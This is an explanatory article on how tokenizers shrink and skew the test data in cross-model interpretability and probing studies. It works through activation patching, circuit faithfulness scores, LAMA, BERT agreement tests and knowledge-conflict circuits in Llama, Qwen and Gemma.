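# How tokenization filters the data in cross-model interpretability comparisons

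## How a tokenizer decides which test items can be used

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. Researchers ask, for instance, which components a language model uses to name a capital city or add two numbers. They often repeat an experiment on several models, because a mechanism found in many models is more informative than one peculiar to a single model.

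A cross-model interpretability comparison needs test items, each consisting of a prompt, its correct answer and, in many designs, a paired counterfactual prompt with its own answer. Language models process text as tokens rather than words or letters, and each model comes with a tokenizer, the fixed procedure that splits text into tokens. Many standard experiments accept an item only if its answer is exactly one token long, or only if its two prompts contain the same number of tokens. Because tokenizers differ, the same list loses different items for different models, and researchers may end up comparing two models on different questions. Sometimes no items remain for a model, so it drops out of the comparison.

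### Tokens and vocabularies

A tokenizer has a vocabulary, which is a numbered list of character strings. The vocabulary of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has 50,257 entries. Each entry has its own row of learned numbers at the model's input and its own score at the output. The tokenizer splits any string that isn't on the list into shorter strings that are.

Many tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. This algorithm finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new symbol, replaces every occurrence, and repeats. Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025), in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, work through the example "aaabdaaabac". The pair "aa" becomes a new symbol Z, which leaves ZabdZabac. Then "ab" becomes Y, which leaves ZYdZYac, and ZY becomes X, which leaves XdXac. The string now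 has five tokens instead of eleven, and the vocabulary has grown from four symbols to seven.

The tokenizer then applies those three merges, unchanged, to new text. The string "aaab" is one token, X. The string "aaac", which differs by one letter, takes three: Z, a and c. They differ in token count only because "aaab" occurred in the text used to build the vocabulary and "aaac" did not. Real vocabularies start from the 256 possible byte values and go through tens of thousands of merges, but whether a name is one token still depends mostly on how often that exact string appeared in the text used to build the tokenizer. The items that pass a token-based filter are therefore skewed towards common strings.

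The splits can look arbitrary. Karpathy and Turgutlu show that GPT-2 keeps the number 127 whole but breaks 677 and 804 into two tokens each. A word in running text nearly always follows a space, so byte-pair encoding tends to merge the space into the word. The blog post *Practical consequences of tokenization details* (2025) shows that in ChatGPT "hello world" becomes tokens 15339 and 1917, while "world hello" becomes 14957 and 24748. The two phrases share no tokens because "world" and " world" are separate vocabulary entries. The space can also change the number of tokens. *LLM breakdown 1/6*, by mikexcohen, reports that in GPT-2 " banana" with its leading space is a single token, while "banana" without it is more than one. Capital letters can matter in the same way. A researcher who checks answers in the wrong form will throw out usable items.

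### Why an answer must be one token

At the end of a prompt, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. Interpretability researchers often measure behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one.

*Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, uses the logit difference to measure performance on the indirect-object task, in which the model has to finish a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. After "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the right token is " Mary", and the logit difference is Logit(" Mary") − Logit(" John"). GPT-2 small averages about 3.5 over eight such prompts. A difference of d makes the right name e^d times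 as probable as the wrong one, so a difference of 3.5 makes it about 33 times as probable.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that taking the logit difference cancels whatever raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that only detects that some name should come next. The logit difference is also close to a sum over the model's components, so researchers can attribute part of it to each one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared it with other metrics and recommend it, partly because measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

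Each logit belongs to exactly one vocabulary entry. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, gives the example question "What is the sum of 13 and 25?". Suppose we pair it with "What is the sum of 13 and 22?", so the answers are 38 and 35. Llama-3.1's tokenizer keeps both numbers whole, so the model has a logit for each and we can subtract one from the other. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 tokenize each digit separately, so they have no entry for either number. Their logits at the end of the prompt can only score the first digit of the answer, which is "3" in both cases. The logit difference is then exactly zero, however well the model can add. The model predicts the second digit, where the answers differ, only after "3" has been added to the prompt. A researcher could choose answers with different first digits, but the experiment would then measure how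 the model finds the tens digit, which is a different task.

The answer (or the name, or the number) must therefore be exactly one token under the model's tokenizer. The counterfactual answer must also be one token, since it is the other term in the subtraction.

### Why paired prompts must have the same length

The second requirement comes from activation patching, the technique of replacing an internal activation with its value from another prompt to see how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda describe it as three runs of the model:

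1. Run the clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activations.
2. Run a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value stored in the clean run.

If the third run moves the answer from "Rome" back towards "Paris", the overwritten component carries something that matters for the answer. Zhang and Nanda measure this shift by subtracting the corrupted run's logit difference from the patched run's, then dividing by the clean run's logit difference minus the corrupted run's. The result is typically between 0 (no effect) and 1 (full recovery).

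To overwrite an activation, an experimenter has to specify a token position as well as a component, because a transformer computes a separate set of activations for every token in the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda identify an attention head's output by layer, head and position. Copying from position 11 of one prompt to position 11 of another makes sense only if the two positions play the same role in their sentences. The prompts in the TransformerLens tutorial are chosen to meet this condition. The sentence in which John gives the bag and the sentence in which Mary gives it are each 15 tokens long, including a start-of-text marker, and they differ only in the eleventh token.

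Suppose the clean prompt is "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" and the corrupted one is "What is the sum of 3 and 25?". Llama-3.1's tokenizer gives "13" and "3" one token each, so the two prompts align. A digit-by-digit tokenizer makes the clean prompt one token longer, which shifts every token from "and" onward one position later. Copying the activations at "and" in the shorter prompt to the same position in the longer one would then overwrite those at the "3" of "13". The experiment would still produce a number, but it would mix the effect of changing the operand with the effect of putting one token's activations in another's place.

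| Test | Llama-3.1 | Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "38" and "35" | one token each: passes | two tokens each: fails the single-token requirement |
| Prompts that differ by "13" and "3" | equal length: passes | lengths differ by one: fails the equal-length requirement |

The equal-length requirement is that two paired prompts must have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. Counting words is not enough to check this. "Eiffel Tower" is two words and "Colosseum" is one, but they may have the same number of tokens, depending on the tokenizer. Padding solves part of the problem. Adding blank tokens on the left, as suggested in TransformerLens, puts the last token of every prompt in the same position, which makes the final logits easy to read. But when two prompts differ in length, this padding misaligns the tokens before the changed word.

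The two requirements often occur together. If the paired prompts differ only in a swapped answer word, and both answers are single tokens, the prompts automatically have the same length. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to study how models resolve conflicts between a fact in the prompt and a fact from training. Both requirements can be relaxed. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025), for instance, treats all the tokens of a word as one unit, so the same analysis can include words of different lengths.

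### Circuits and faithfulness

Patching one component at a time shows which components matter. Many studies then claim to have found a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out the task. Mueller and colleagues define a circuit on the model's computation graph, where the nodes are typically attention heads or whole sublayers and the edges represent the flow of information between them.

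A claimed circuit needs a test, and the usual one is faithfulness. The experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit, which means replacing those activations with values that do not carry the information in question, and checks how much of the full model's behaviour is left. Mueller and colleagues use the formula

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the logit difference between the correct answers to the original and the counterfactual prompt, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. To take made-up numbers, suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 2.9. Then f = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8, and the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Because f changes with the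 size of the circuit, Mueller and colleagues compute it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and score a method by the area under the resulting curve or by the area between the curve and the line f = 1.

This formula imposes both tokenization requirements. The quantity m is a logit difference, so it needs single-token answers. In the benchmark's main setting, the ablated components take their values from the counterfactual prompt, so the two prompts' tokens have to align. An item that fails either requirement has no value of m. Researchers start from an item pool, the full set of items before any model-specific filter, but they can average only over the surviving set, the items that meet both requirements for a given model. Two models with f = 0.8 may have been scored on different surviving sets.

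How much the loss of items matters depends on whether the model uses the same mechanism for them, and patching the remaining items cannot show whether it does. Heimersheim and Nanda say plainly that patching always relies on a distribution of prompts and doesn't establish how the model behaves outside it. Removing items because of how they tokenize changes that distribution, usually without anyone having chosen the change.

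### Unequal pairs in a study of corrupted inputs

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how language models still reach the right answer when part of the prompt is damaged. They damaged prompts by deleting words ("dropout"), swapping words for function words such as "the" and "of" ("replacement"), shuffling the letters inside a word ("spelling"), or inserting irrelevant sentences ("distractor"). They tested five pretrained models from the Gemma, OLMo, Llama and Qwen series, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. They also trained small transformers on number sequences.

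Garg and Beck's patching experiments show that in early layers, restoring the activations at damaged positions has the largest effect on the output. In later layers, restoring activations at undamaged positions has a larger effect, especially at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. They first found this pattern in one of their small models and report that it replicates in the pretrained ones.

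The equal-length requirement excludes no data for the small models. Garg and Beck built that tokenizer themselves and gave every integer from 0 to 13,000 its own token, so swapping one number for another cannot change the length of a prompt. The pretrained models come with their own tokenizers, and for them the requirement does exclude data. Dropout deletes words, which shortens a prompt, and distractor inserts sentences, which lengthens it, so Garg and Beck left both out of the patching analysis. These are half of the corruption types, and dropout is one of the two that reduce accuracy the most. Garg and Beck also excluded every replacement and spelling pair whose clean and damaged versions differ in token count.

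They do not report how many pairs that was for any model, but it may well have been a large share. Where their supplement covers patching, they describe replacement and spelling as corruptions that preserve length. In its earlier list of corruption modes, they put replacement among those that change the number of tokens and say that spelling preserves it only approximately. The earlier description fits better with how tokenizers work. A function word is normally a single token, so substituting one for a two-token word shortens the prompt. A shuffled word such as "hndas", for "hands", is rare, so a byte-pair tokenizer will usually split it into more tokens than the original. At high corruption rates, most of the eligible words change. The two prompts in a pair then have the same length only if none of the changes alters the token count or the changes happen to cancel out. If they cancel out,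 the tokens between those changes are still misaligned.

The two-phase pattern may still hold, but the evidence for it in pretrained models probably leans towards lightly damaged prompts and common words, and the selection of prompts depends on each model's tokenizer. Prompts are lost because the method has to align them, not because of the data itself. Garg and Beck trained simple classifiers to predict, from the activations at the last token alone, whether a model would fail on a damaged prompt. These classifiers need no alignment between prompts, and they cover all four kinds of damage.

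Before any of this, Garg and Beck exclude examples longer than 250 tokens, counting the chat formatting added for each model. A reading passage near that limit can be short enough for one model and too long for another.

### Items, categories and models

Tokenization can remove single items, whole categories of items or whole models, and each kind of loss affects a comparison differently. Losing scattered items, for example because one city's name splits and another's does not, shifts the average towards common strings but leaves the task broadly the same. Losing a whole category narrows the task. Pandere and colleagues lost every item about who wrote a book or founded a company, because the answers were people's names and none of those items passed for any of their models. The remaining circuit may still be called a "factual recall" circuit in a paper's title, but it provides no evidence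 about the recall of people's names. Garg and Beck also lost whole categories, their dropout and distractor prompts, because of the equal-length requirement.

When a model is excluded, the claim that a mechanism holds across models rests on evidence from one fewer model. Mueller and colleagues left Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 out of their comparison of arithmetic circuits because those models' tokenizers split numbers into single digits. Readers can notice a missing model from a gap or missing column in the results table, but the table has no such gap when scattered test items are dropped.

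All of these losses are easy to confuse with those from the correct-answer filter, the common practice of keeping only the items a model already answers correctly. This filter is reasonable, since there is little point in looking for the mechanism of an ability the model does not show. In the part of their benchmark that looks for individual variables inside a model, Mueller and colleagues drop every example on which the model gets the original prompt or any of its counterfactuals wrong.

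The correct-answer filter also removes different items for different models, but its losses depend on what each model has learned. They can therefore differ between two sizes in one model family (models released as one series, such as Pythia or Llama 3), or between two versions of one model. Tokenization losses depend only on the tokenizer, so a researcher can work them out without running the model. They are identical for all models that share a tokenizer, as models in one family usually do.

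For the benchmark's indirect-object task, Mueller and colleagues made sure that every name in the 40,000 sentences is a single token for all the models they tested, so the single-token requirement removes no sentences. Yet Llama-3.1 8B gets only 71% of the public test items right, while the far smaller Qwen-2.5 0.5B gets 99%. A correct-answer filter would therefore remove many more items for Llama than for Qwen, even though tokenization removes none for either. On addition, Llama gets 96% right and Qwen 37%, and the tokenizers also treat the numbers differently. If a researcher applied both filters to addition and published only the number of items left, readers could not tell whether items were removed because the model cannot add or because its tokenizer splits the answer.

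### When a filter is silent

When a paper reports only the final number of items, or no number at all, readers cannot tell how many items tokenization removed, which kinds they were, or whether each model lost the same ones. Pandere and colleagues list the items in their source dataset and the items that remain after filtering, for each type of fact and each model, so readers can see the two empty categories. Garg and Beck state their rule for excluding pairs but not the resulting count. Stating the rule is better than omitting it, because another researcher with the same tokenizers and prompts could reconstruct the count, but most readers will not do so.

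Tokenizer filtering is hardest to notice when it happens before the dataset is built. The TransformerLens tutorial advises choosing names that are single tokens from the start, and the indirect-object sentences that Zhang and Nanda use contain only such names. Because no items are dropped later, a paper can truthfully report that it used every item in its dataset. Mueller and colleagues apply the same kind of selection across several models, keeping only the items that pass for every model in a comparison, which form a shared item set. All their models are then tested on the same sentences, but the range of names is narrower, and readers cannot tell from the number of sentences in the finished dataset how many names were ruled out.

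## Early probes of facts and grammar: LAMA and BERT

Researchers were already recording these losses in 2019, when they began testing BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. Their tests examined BERT's behaviour rather than its internal parts, but had the same single-token requirement. Google trained BERT to fill in masked words using the text on both sides, rather than to continue a text from left to right. Each mask stands for exactly one token, so BERT can fill it only with one of the roughly 30,000 entries in its vocabulary, which rules out any word that the tokenizer splits.

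### Goldberg's discarded verbs

*Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) tested whether BERT makes English verbs agree with their subjects. For example, Goldberg masked "is" in "the game that the guard hates is bad" and counted BERT as correct if it scored "is" higher than "are".

The sentences came from three earlier studies of LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. Linzen and colleagues collected theirs from Wikipedia. Gulordava and colleagues replaced the content words of real sentences with random ones, which left the sentences grammatical but meaningless. Marvin and Linzen used templates to generate pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not.

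An item was usable only if BERT's vocabulary contained both the singular and plural forms of the verb. It did not contain "swims" or "admires", so Goldberg discarded 23,368 of Marvin and Linzen's 152,300 pairs, or about 15%. The same rule removed 680 of the Wikipedia sentences and 28 of the nonsense pairs. Goldberg lists the verb forms responsible, 108 for the Wikipedia sentences and eight for the nonsense pairs. Many are ordinary words, such as "achieve", "predict", "imagine" and "complain". Some may have failed only because their other form is less common and was missing from the vocabulary.

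The losses from the template sentences were uneven. The first four columns of figures in the table below come from Goldberg's results. The last column, calculated from them, gives the range of accuracy BERT could have had on all the pairs, from getting every discarded pair wrong to getting every one right.

| Construction | Pairs kept | Lost | BERT (base) | LSTM | BERT's possible range on all pairs |
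|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb inside a relative clause: "the farmer that the parents **love** swims" | 15,960 of 22,400 | 29% | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.68–0.96 |
| Verb after a relative clause: "the farmer that the parents love **swims**" | 19,680 of 22,400 | 12% | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.78–0.90 |
| Verb in a complement: "the bankers knew the officer **smiles**" | 1,440 of 1,680 | 14% | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.85 |
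| "Himself" or "themselves" after a relative clause | 22,400 of 22,400 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

In the second row, BERT beats the LSTM whatever it would have done with the missing pairs. In the first row it might not, because the filter removed more than a quarter of the pairs and the gap between the models is smaller. The LSTM's lead in the third row is also safe. (The kept pairs for all constructions imply a loss of 23,260, slightly less than the total Goldberg gives.)

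Goldberg warns that the numbers are "not strictly comparable" to those in the earlier studies, partly because of the missing verbs. BERT's input also includes the words after the verb, and its training data was larger. Goldberg removed some other items for reasons unrelated to the tokenizer, such as sentences from the first two studies with "is" or "are", because the words after the verb can give the answer away.

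Wolf (2019), in *Some additional experiments extending the tech report "Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities"*, ran OpenAI's first GPT model on the same sentences. GPT reads from left to right, so it can score a verb of several tokens by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Wolf still kept only the items that had survived for BERT, so that both models faced the same test. GPT's tokenizer split some of the remaining verbs, and leaving those out as well had no significant effect on the results. This is some evidence that the filter is harmless, but Wolf gives no figures for this comparison, and the BERT filter had already removed the pairs with "swims" and "admires".

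### LAMA and its common vocabulary

Facts are harder to test in this way than grammar because many of the answers are names. Later in 2019, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced LAMA ("language model analysis") in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. Each fact in LAMA has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, born-in and Florence. They turned each fact into a cloze prompt, a sentence with a gap where the object belongs, such as "Dante was born in ___". They then ranked the candidate words by the model's score for the gap. Their main measure, precision at one, is the percentage of facts for which the correct object ranks first.

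LAMA includes only facts whose object is a single token. One of its sources, Google-RE, holds about 60,000 facts from Wikipedia in five relations. Petroni and colleagues used place of birth, date of birth and place of death, and dropped the other two because most of their objects were longer than one token. They applied the same limit to ConceptNet, a collection of commonsense facts, and to SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, from which they took 305 questions. The largest source was T-REx, which supplied 34,039 facts in 41 relations from the database Wikidata.

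LAMA accepts only single-token answers, for two reasons. Producing a longer answer requires choosing a search procedure and its settings, such as how many partial answers to keep, how to correct for length and how heavily to penalize repetition. These choices affect the score, so the test would no longer measure only what the model has learned. Generating several tokens reliably was also still an open research problem, particularly for models like BERT that use the text on both sides of a missing word.

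Petroni and colleagues compared six models: two versions of BERT, two of the older ELMo, and one each of Transformer-XL and fairseq-fconv. ELMo's vocabulary has about 800,000 entries and BERT's has about 30,000, and ranking the right word first is harder with more candidates. The researchers therefore had every model rank only the roughly 21,000 tokens shared by all the vocabularies. All six models were tested on the same facts with the same candidates, which makes the comparison much fairer than testing each model on a different surviving set of facts. But requiring a shared vocabulary excluded OpenAI's first GPT, because its vocabulary was lower-case and LAMA is case-sensitive.

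The larger BERT model ranked the right object first for 32.3% of the T-REx facts, compared with 18.3% for Transformer-XL, the best of the non-BERT language models. A system designed to extract facts from text reached 33.8%, with help in matching names. Petroni and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the knowledge stored in the models, since a better-worded prompt might produce more correct answers.

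The single-token requirement, by contrast, probably made BERT's score higher than it would have been on a fuller range of objects. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT did better on objects that occurred more often in its training text, and single-token words tend to be common. The 32.3% is therefore a lower bound for these facts but not for facts in general.

### Multilingual BERT

Bacon and Regier (2019) extended Goldberg's test to 26 languages in *Does BERT agree?*, using almost a million examples. They masked the noun or pronoun that another word has to agree with, then compared the average probability of all the words with the right grammatical features to the average probability of those with the wrong ones. BERT got 94.3% of the examples right. An average example had 1,468 candidate words, compared with two in Goldberg's test, so losing one word matters much less. But Bacon and Regier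 removed every candidate that was not in BERT's vocabulary, and ignored examples left with fewer than ten right or ten wrong candidates. For every language except English, they used multilingual BERT, a version trained on many languages. Languages that are poorly represented in its vocabulary probably lost the most data.

*Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues, 2020) shows how large such losses can be. Its test set, CLAMS, extends the Marvin and Linzen templates to French, German, Hebrew and Russian. Multilingual BERT has one vocabulary of 110,000 entries for all its languages, which leaves fewer whole words for each. For verbs inside a relative clause, no pairs were usable in the four added languages. In English, 5,320 pairs were usable, exactly a third of the 15,960 usable with the English-only BERT, as would happen if only one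 of three verbs were left.

Mueller and colleagues then compared the two BERT models in English, each on the pairs that survived its own tokenizer's filter. They conclude that multilingual BERT is generally somewhat worse, although it did better on some constructions. Its largest lead is on the verb in a complement, where it scored 1.00 on 960 pairs and English BERT scored 0.83 on 1,440, which is about 245 errors. If the 960 pairs are all among the 1,440, English BERT was tested on 480 pairs that multilingual BERT was not, and all 245 errors could be among those 480. The two models would then tie on the pairs they share, so the 17-point lead might come entirely from the tokenizer.

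### A wider range of verbs

The hand-written templates used few verbs even before any filtering. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) started instead from a list of 3,562 English verbs. It kept a verb only if both of its present-tense forms were single tokens, for the same reason as Goldberg. The models tested included both the uncased version of BERT and the cased version, which distinguishes capital letters from lowercase ones.

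| Model | Verbs kept | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 980 | 28% |
| BERT, uncased | 1,159 | 33% |
| GPT-2 and RoBERTa | 1,265 | 36% |

Newman and colleagues scored each model on a sentence by giving every verb equal weight:

$$\text{EW} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \mathbf{1}\left[P(\ell_+ \mid c) > P(\ell_- \mid c)\right]$$

Here c is the sentence with its verb removed, ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the correct and incorrect forms of a verb, and the bracket is 1 if the model prefers the correct form and 0 otherwise. Because the list of verbs, 𝓛, depends on the tokenizer, Newman and colleagues note that their results are "not comparable between models".

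Within each model, however, they could compare the long list of verbs with the short one from the templates, and the long list nearly always gave lower scores. For verbs in a complement, cased BERT fell from 0.89 to 0.67 and GPT-2 from 0.89 to 0.65. For the simplest sentences, cased BERT fell only from 1.00 to 0.94. The models did worst on verbs to which they gave low probability in the sentence, with scores up to 40% lower. Some of these verbs make little sense there, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, testing only a handful of common verbs clearly overstated how generally the models apply the rule. The long list still leaves out about two-thirds of the verbs Newman and colleagues started with, and the omitted verbs are probably rarer on average than the ones they kept.

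Rarity alone can cause errors. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained their own BERT models to control how often each verb appeared. They removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the training text, then put back between 1 and 10,000 examples of each form and trained a new model each time. The more often a verb appeared in training, the fewer agreement errors the models made with it. Because they trained their own models, Wei and colleagues could have added any verb they wanted to the vocabulary. They too still required both forms to be in the vocabulary when they built their set of nonsense sentences, which left 379 candidate verbs.

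Goldberg's result on nonsense sentences also looks weaker in light of later work. The base version of BERT had scored at least 0.81, and the large version at least 0.75, when nouns of the opposite number stood between subject and verb, but only 72 of the nonsense pairs had such nouns. *Does BERT really agree?* (Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau, 2022) used 10,000 nonsense sentences for each construction, generated from a large stock of words. BERT still did well when no noun intervened, but fell close to chance when one did. Lasri and colleagues varied all the words in the sentence, so their result concerns vocabulary in general rather than the tokenizer, but it suggests that a good score on a narrow set of words may not carry over to others.

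### How many facts other models would lose

LAMA became a standard test, and researchers wanted to run it on newer models with different tokenizers. In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) examined how this would limit the test data, starting with 194 country names. Cased BERT splits 32% of them, uncased BERT 27%, and RoBERTa, a later model based on BERT, 88%. Capitalization alone can determine whether a name is split. Cased BERT splits "Togo" into "To" and "go", while uncased BERT has "togo" as one token.

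They also calculated the share of LAMA's own facts that would be lost for RoBERTa and for its multilingual version, XLM-RoBERTa.

| Relation | Lost for XLM-RoBERTa | Lost for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Has-capital | 45.8% | 89.8% |
| Capital-of | 32.1% | 81.6% |
| On-continent | 74.5% | 80.2% |
| Instrument | 58.7% | 100% |
| Mean | 31.7% | 62.9% |

These losses add to earlier ones, because Petroni and colleagues had already limited LAMA's objects to single tokens for BERT and the other models they tested. Facts selected to suit BERT will suit a model with another tokenizer less well. For RoBERTa, no facts remain in the relation about musical instruments.

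A high percentage of lost facts can come from only a few missing answers. Wiland and colleagues point out that "Antarctica" is the answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about continents, mostly because Wikidata lists so many small islands there. XLM-RoBERTa loses 74.5% of these facts, which is possible only if its tokenizer splits "Antarctica", so that one word accounts for nearly all of the loss.

The RoBERTa figures are also in serious doubt because Wiland and colleagues do not state whether they put a space in front of each name before tokenizing it. RoBERTa, like GPT-2, has separate vocabulary entries for words with and without a leading space. An example in the documentation for *RoBERTa* asks where a certain calendar is official, and the model's top answer is " India", with the space. If Wiland and colleagues tokenized the bare names, they would have counted a country as lost whenever the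 bare form splits, even if the form RoBERTa uses mid-sentence is a single token. The 88% and 62.9% would then be too high, perhaps by a lot. BERT's figures don't have this problem, because its tokenizer marks the later pieces of a word and not the space before it.

Newman and colleagues kept more verbs for RoBERTa than for either version of BERT, but Wiland and colleagues found that RoBERTa splits far more country names than BERT does. This gives some reason to suspect that the missing spaces caused the extra splits, although RoBERTa's vocabulary may also cover names less well than verbs. Running the tokenizer on the 194 names with and without the spaces would show whether the spaces are responsible.

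### What a reader could recover

All of these studies state the rule they used, but they differ in how far a reader can trace its effects.

| Study | What it reports about the losses | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | Number discarded from each source, pairs kept for each construction, and the verb forms responsible | BERT's accuracy on the discarded items |
| Petroni and colleagues | Reasons for the rule, relations dropped, and facts kept | Number of facts lost, and whose vocabulary ruled them out |
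| Bacon and Regier | The rule only | Number of words and examples lost |
| Mueller and colleagues (CLAMS) | Pairs kept for each construction, language and BERT model | Scores on the pairs that both English tests kept |
| Newman and colleagues | Size of the starting list and number of verbs kept for each model | Scores on the verbs that all models kept |
| Wiland and colleagues | Share lost, by model and relation | Whether the names had a leading space |

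Goldberg's short report is the most complete, and it is the only one with enough detail to calculate the range of possible scores given above. LAMA's losses are much harder to reconstruct. LAMA uses 5,527 of the roughly 60,000 facts in Google-RE, but Petroni and colleagues do not say how many of the missing facts belonged to the two relations they dropped and how many they removed from the other three. Because they used a common vocabulary, a reader also cannot tell whether an excluded answer was missing from BERT's vocabulary or only from another model's.

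A reader with the original data and the tokenizers could fill in many of these counts today, but a test with a single mask cannot score the items that were filtered out. Wiland and colleagues built BEAR partly for this reason. It compares whole sentences, so answers can have any number of tokens.

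## Knowledge-conflict circuits in Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Comparing whole sentences is enough to test what a model knows, but most methods for finding circuits need one logit per answer. Because of this requirement, Pandere and colleagues kept only part of their dataset in their work on knowledge conflicts. They started with 2,146 items and kept 764 for two of their three model families and 870 for the third.

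### Rewiring or gating

A model given the prompt "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of" can repeat the false answer, "basketball", or give the answer it learned in training, "soccer". Earlier studies traced this choice to a small number of attention heads in the later layers. Context heads raise the score of the answer in the prompt, memory heads raise the score of the answer learned in training, and some heads do both.

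Pandere and colleagues asked what instruction tuning does to these heads. Instruction tuning is the extra training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows requests. It might make the model use a largely new set of heads, which they call rewiring, or it might change how strongly the same heads act, which they call gating. Under gating, tools developed on a base model, such as methods for switching off particular heads, should also work on its tuned version.

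They compared the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. The facts came from ParaConflict, a dataset that Li, Chen and Tong (2025) built from Wikidata for *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. Each fact comes with a false statement in two forms. The short form is a single sentence, as in the Messi prompt, and the long form surrounds the same falsehood with several sentences of invented evidence.

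To measure behaviour, Pandere and colleagues let each model write up to ten tokens and recorded how often it gave the false answer. For the short form, tuning cut this rate from 67.5% to 26.3% for Llama, from 64.5% to 22.0% for Qwen and from 87.0% to 36.9% for Gemma. Tuning made much less difference to the long form, where every model still gave the false answer at least 87% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, they took the logit difference L, here the false answer minus the true one, and estimated how much it would change if each head's output changed slightly. A related method ranked the edges between components. They then compared the top of each list in the base model (A) with the top of the same list in the tuned model (B), using the Jaccard index:

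$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

They decided in advance to call an overlap above 0.6 high and one below 0.3 low. They classified a result as gating if it combined a high overlap between heads with a large change in behaviour, and as "strict" gating if the edges also had a high overlap.

| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of heads (nodes) | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Overlap of top 50 edges | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
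| Fall in rate of false answers, short form | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Verdict | strict gating | gating, edges ambiguous | gating, edges ambiguous |

Two of these results are only just above the threshold. The figure for heads is the average of the overlaps for the top ten context heads and the top ten memory heads. Qwen's two versions share eight context heads and seven memory heads, which gives (8/12 + 7/13) / 2, or about 0.603. With one fewer shared head, the average would be at most 0.55. Llama's two versions share 38 of their top 50 edges, which gives 38/62, or 0.613. With 37 shared edges, Llama would have had the same label as Qwen and Gemma.

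Other evidence supports gating itself more strongly. When Pandere and colleagues ranked all the heads in a single list, Qwen's two versions shared nine of their top ten heads for the short form and all ten for the long form. Two random lists of ten would rarely share more than one. Switching off the five leading context heads cut the base models' rate of false answers by 31 to 83 percentage points, while switching off random heads in the same layers changed it by no more than about three points on average. For the facts they tested, tuning probably acts on largely the same heads.

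### What the single-token requirement removed

An item was kept for a model only if its true and false answers were both single tokens under that model's tokenizer. The counts in this table are from Pandere and colleagues, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

| Relation | Items in ParaConflict | Kept for Llama and Qwen | Kept for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete–Sport | 532 | 532 (100%) | 532 (100%) |
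| Official Language | 193 | 124 (64%) | 150 (78%) |
| Company–Headquarter | 500 | 88 (18%) | 138 (28%) |
| World–Capital | 218 | 20 (9%) | 50 (23%) |
| Book–Author | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Company–Founder | 203 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,146 | 764 (36%) | 870 (41%) |

Sport makes up a quarter of ParaConflict, but 70% of the items left after filtering for Llama and Qwen and 61% for Gemma. The two relations whose answers are people's names make up a third of ParaConflict, and filtering removes all 703 of their items. Capitals fall from 10% of the items to less than 3% for Llama and Qwen.

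The filter removes many items partly because both the true and the false capital must be single tokens. If 30% of capitals were single tokens and each false capital were picked at random from the same list, only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the items would survive, which is the actual rate for Llama and Qwen. Pandere and colleagues do not report how many items failed on the true answer and how many on the false one. They also do not say whether they tested each name with the space that precedes it in a sentence, which could change the counts considerably.

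Results averaged over these items mostly reflect the sport items. Pandere and colleagues do not report separate head rankings for each relation, and a head that mattered only for capitals would be unlikely to reach the top ten because capitals supply 20 of the 764 items. They could check for such relation-specific heads in their existing data by repeating the ranking on the 124 language items or the 88 headquarters items alone.

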